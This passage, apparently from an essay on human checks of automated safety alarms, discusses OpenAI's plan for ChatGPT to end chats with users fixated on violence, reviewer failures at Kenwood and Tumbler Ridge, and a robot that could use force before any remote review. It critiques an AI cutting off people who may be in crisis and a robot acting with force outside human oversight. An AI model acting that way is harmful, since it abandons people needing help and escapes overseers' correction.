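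| School gun alert | Can bring armed police | Omnilert's staff, then school safety staff |
| School drone | Can injure someone | The pilot |

Ending chats fits this pattern least well. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and may pause the account if that happens repeatedly. Most people it cuts off will probably never attack anyone, but some may be in a crisis they have mentioned nowhere else. If someone does intend an attack, ending the chat removes the chance to talk them out of it. Asking a question or pointing the person to a crisis line would keep open the chance to help someone in crisis or dissuade an attacker.

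A human check can fail in more than one way. At Kenwood the reviewers were right, but the officers never heard from them. OpenAI had the chats months before Tumbler Ridge and did not report them. When several people check the same alarm, their agreement may mean little. An officer who reads a referral from OpenAI may take it as confirmation that the messages are serious, although the company's reviewer had only the same messages to go on. The officer and the reviewer can then make the same mistake, as the robot's camera and microphone can. Police can guard against that by finding out something new before they use force, such as whether the person owns a weapon or what a relative says about him.

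A company reviewing chats may have days to check an estimate, and the reviewers at Kenwood needed two minutes. The man with the footrest will reach the wheelchair in seconds, too soon for a remote reviewer to check the robot's estimate, so nobody would have reviewed any force the robot used on him.
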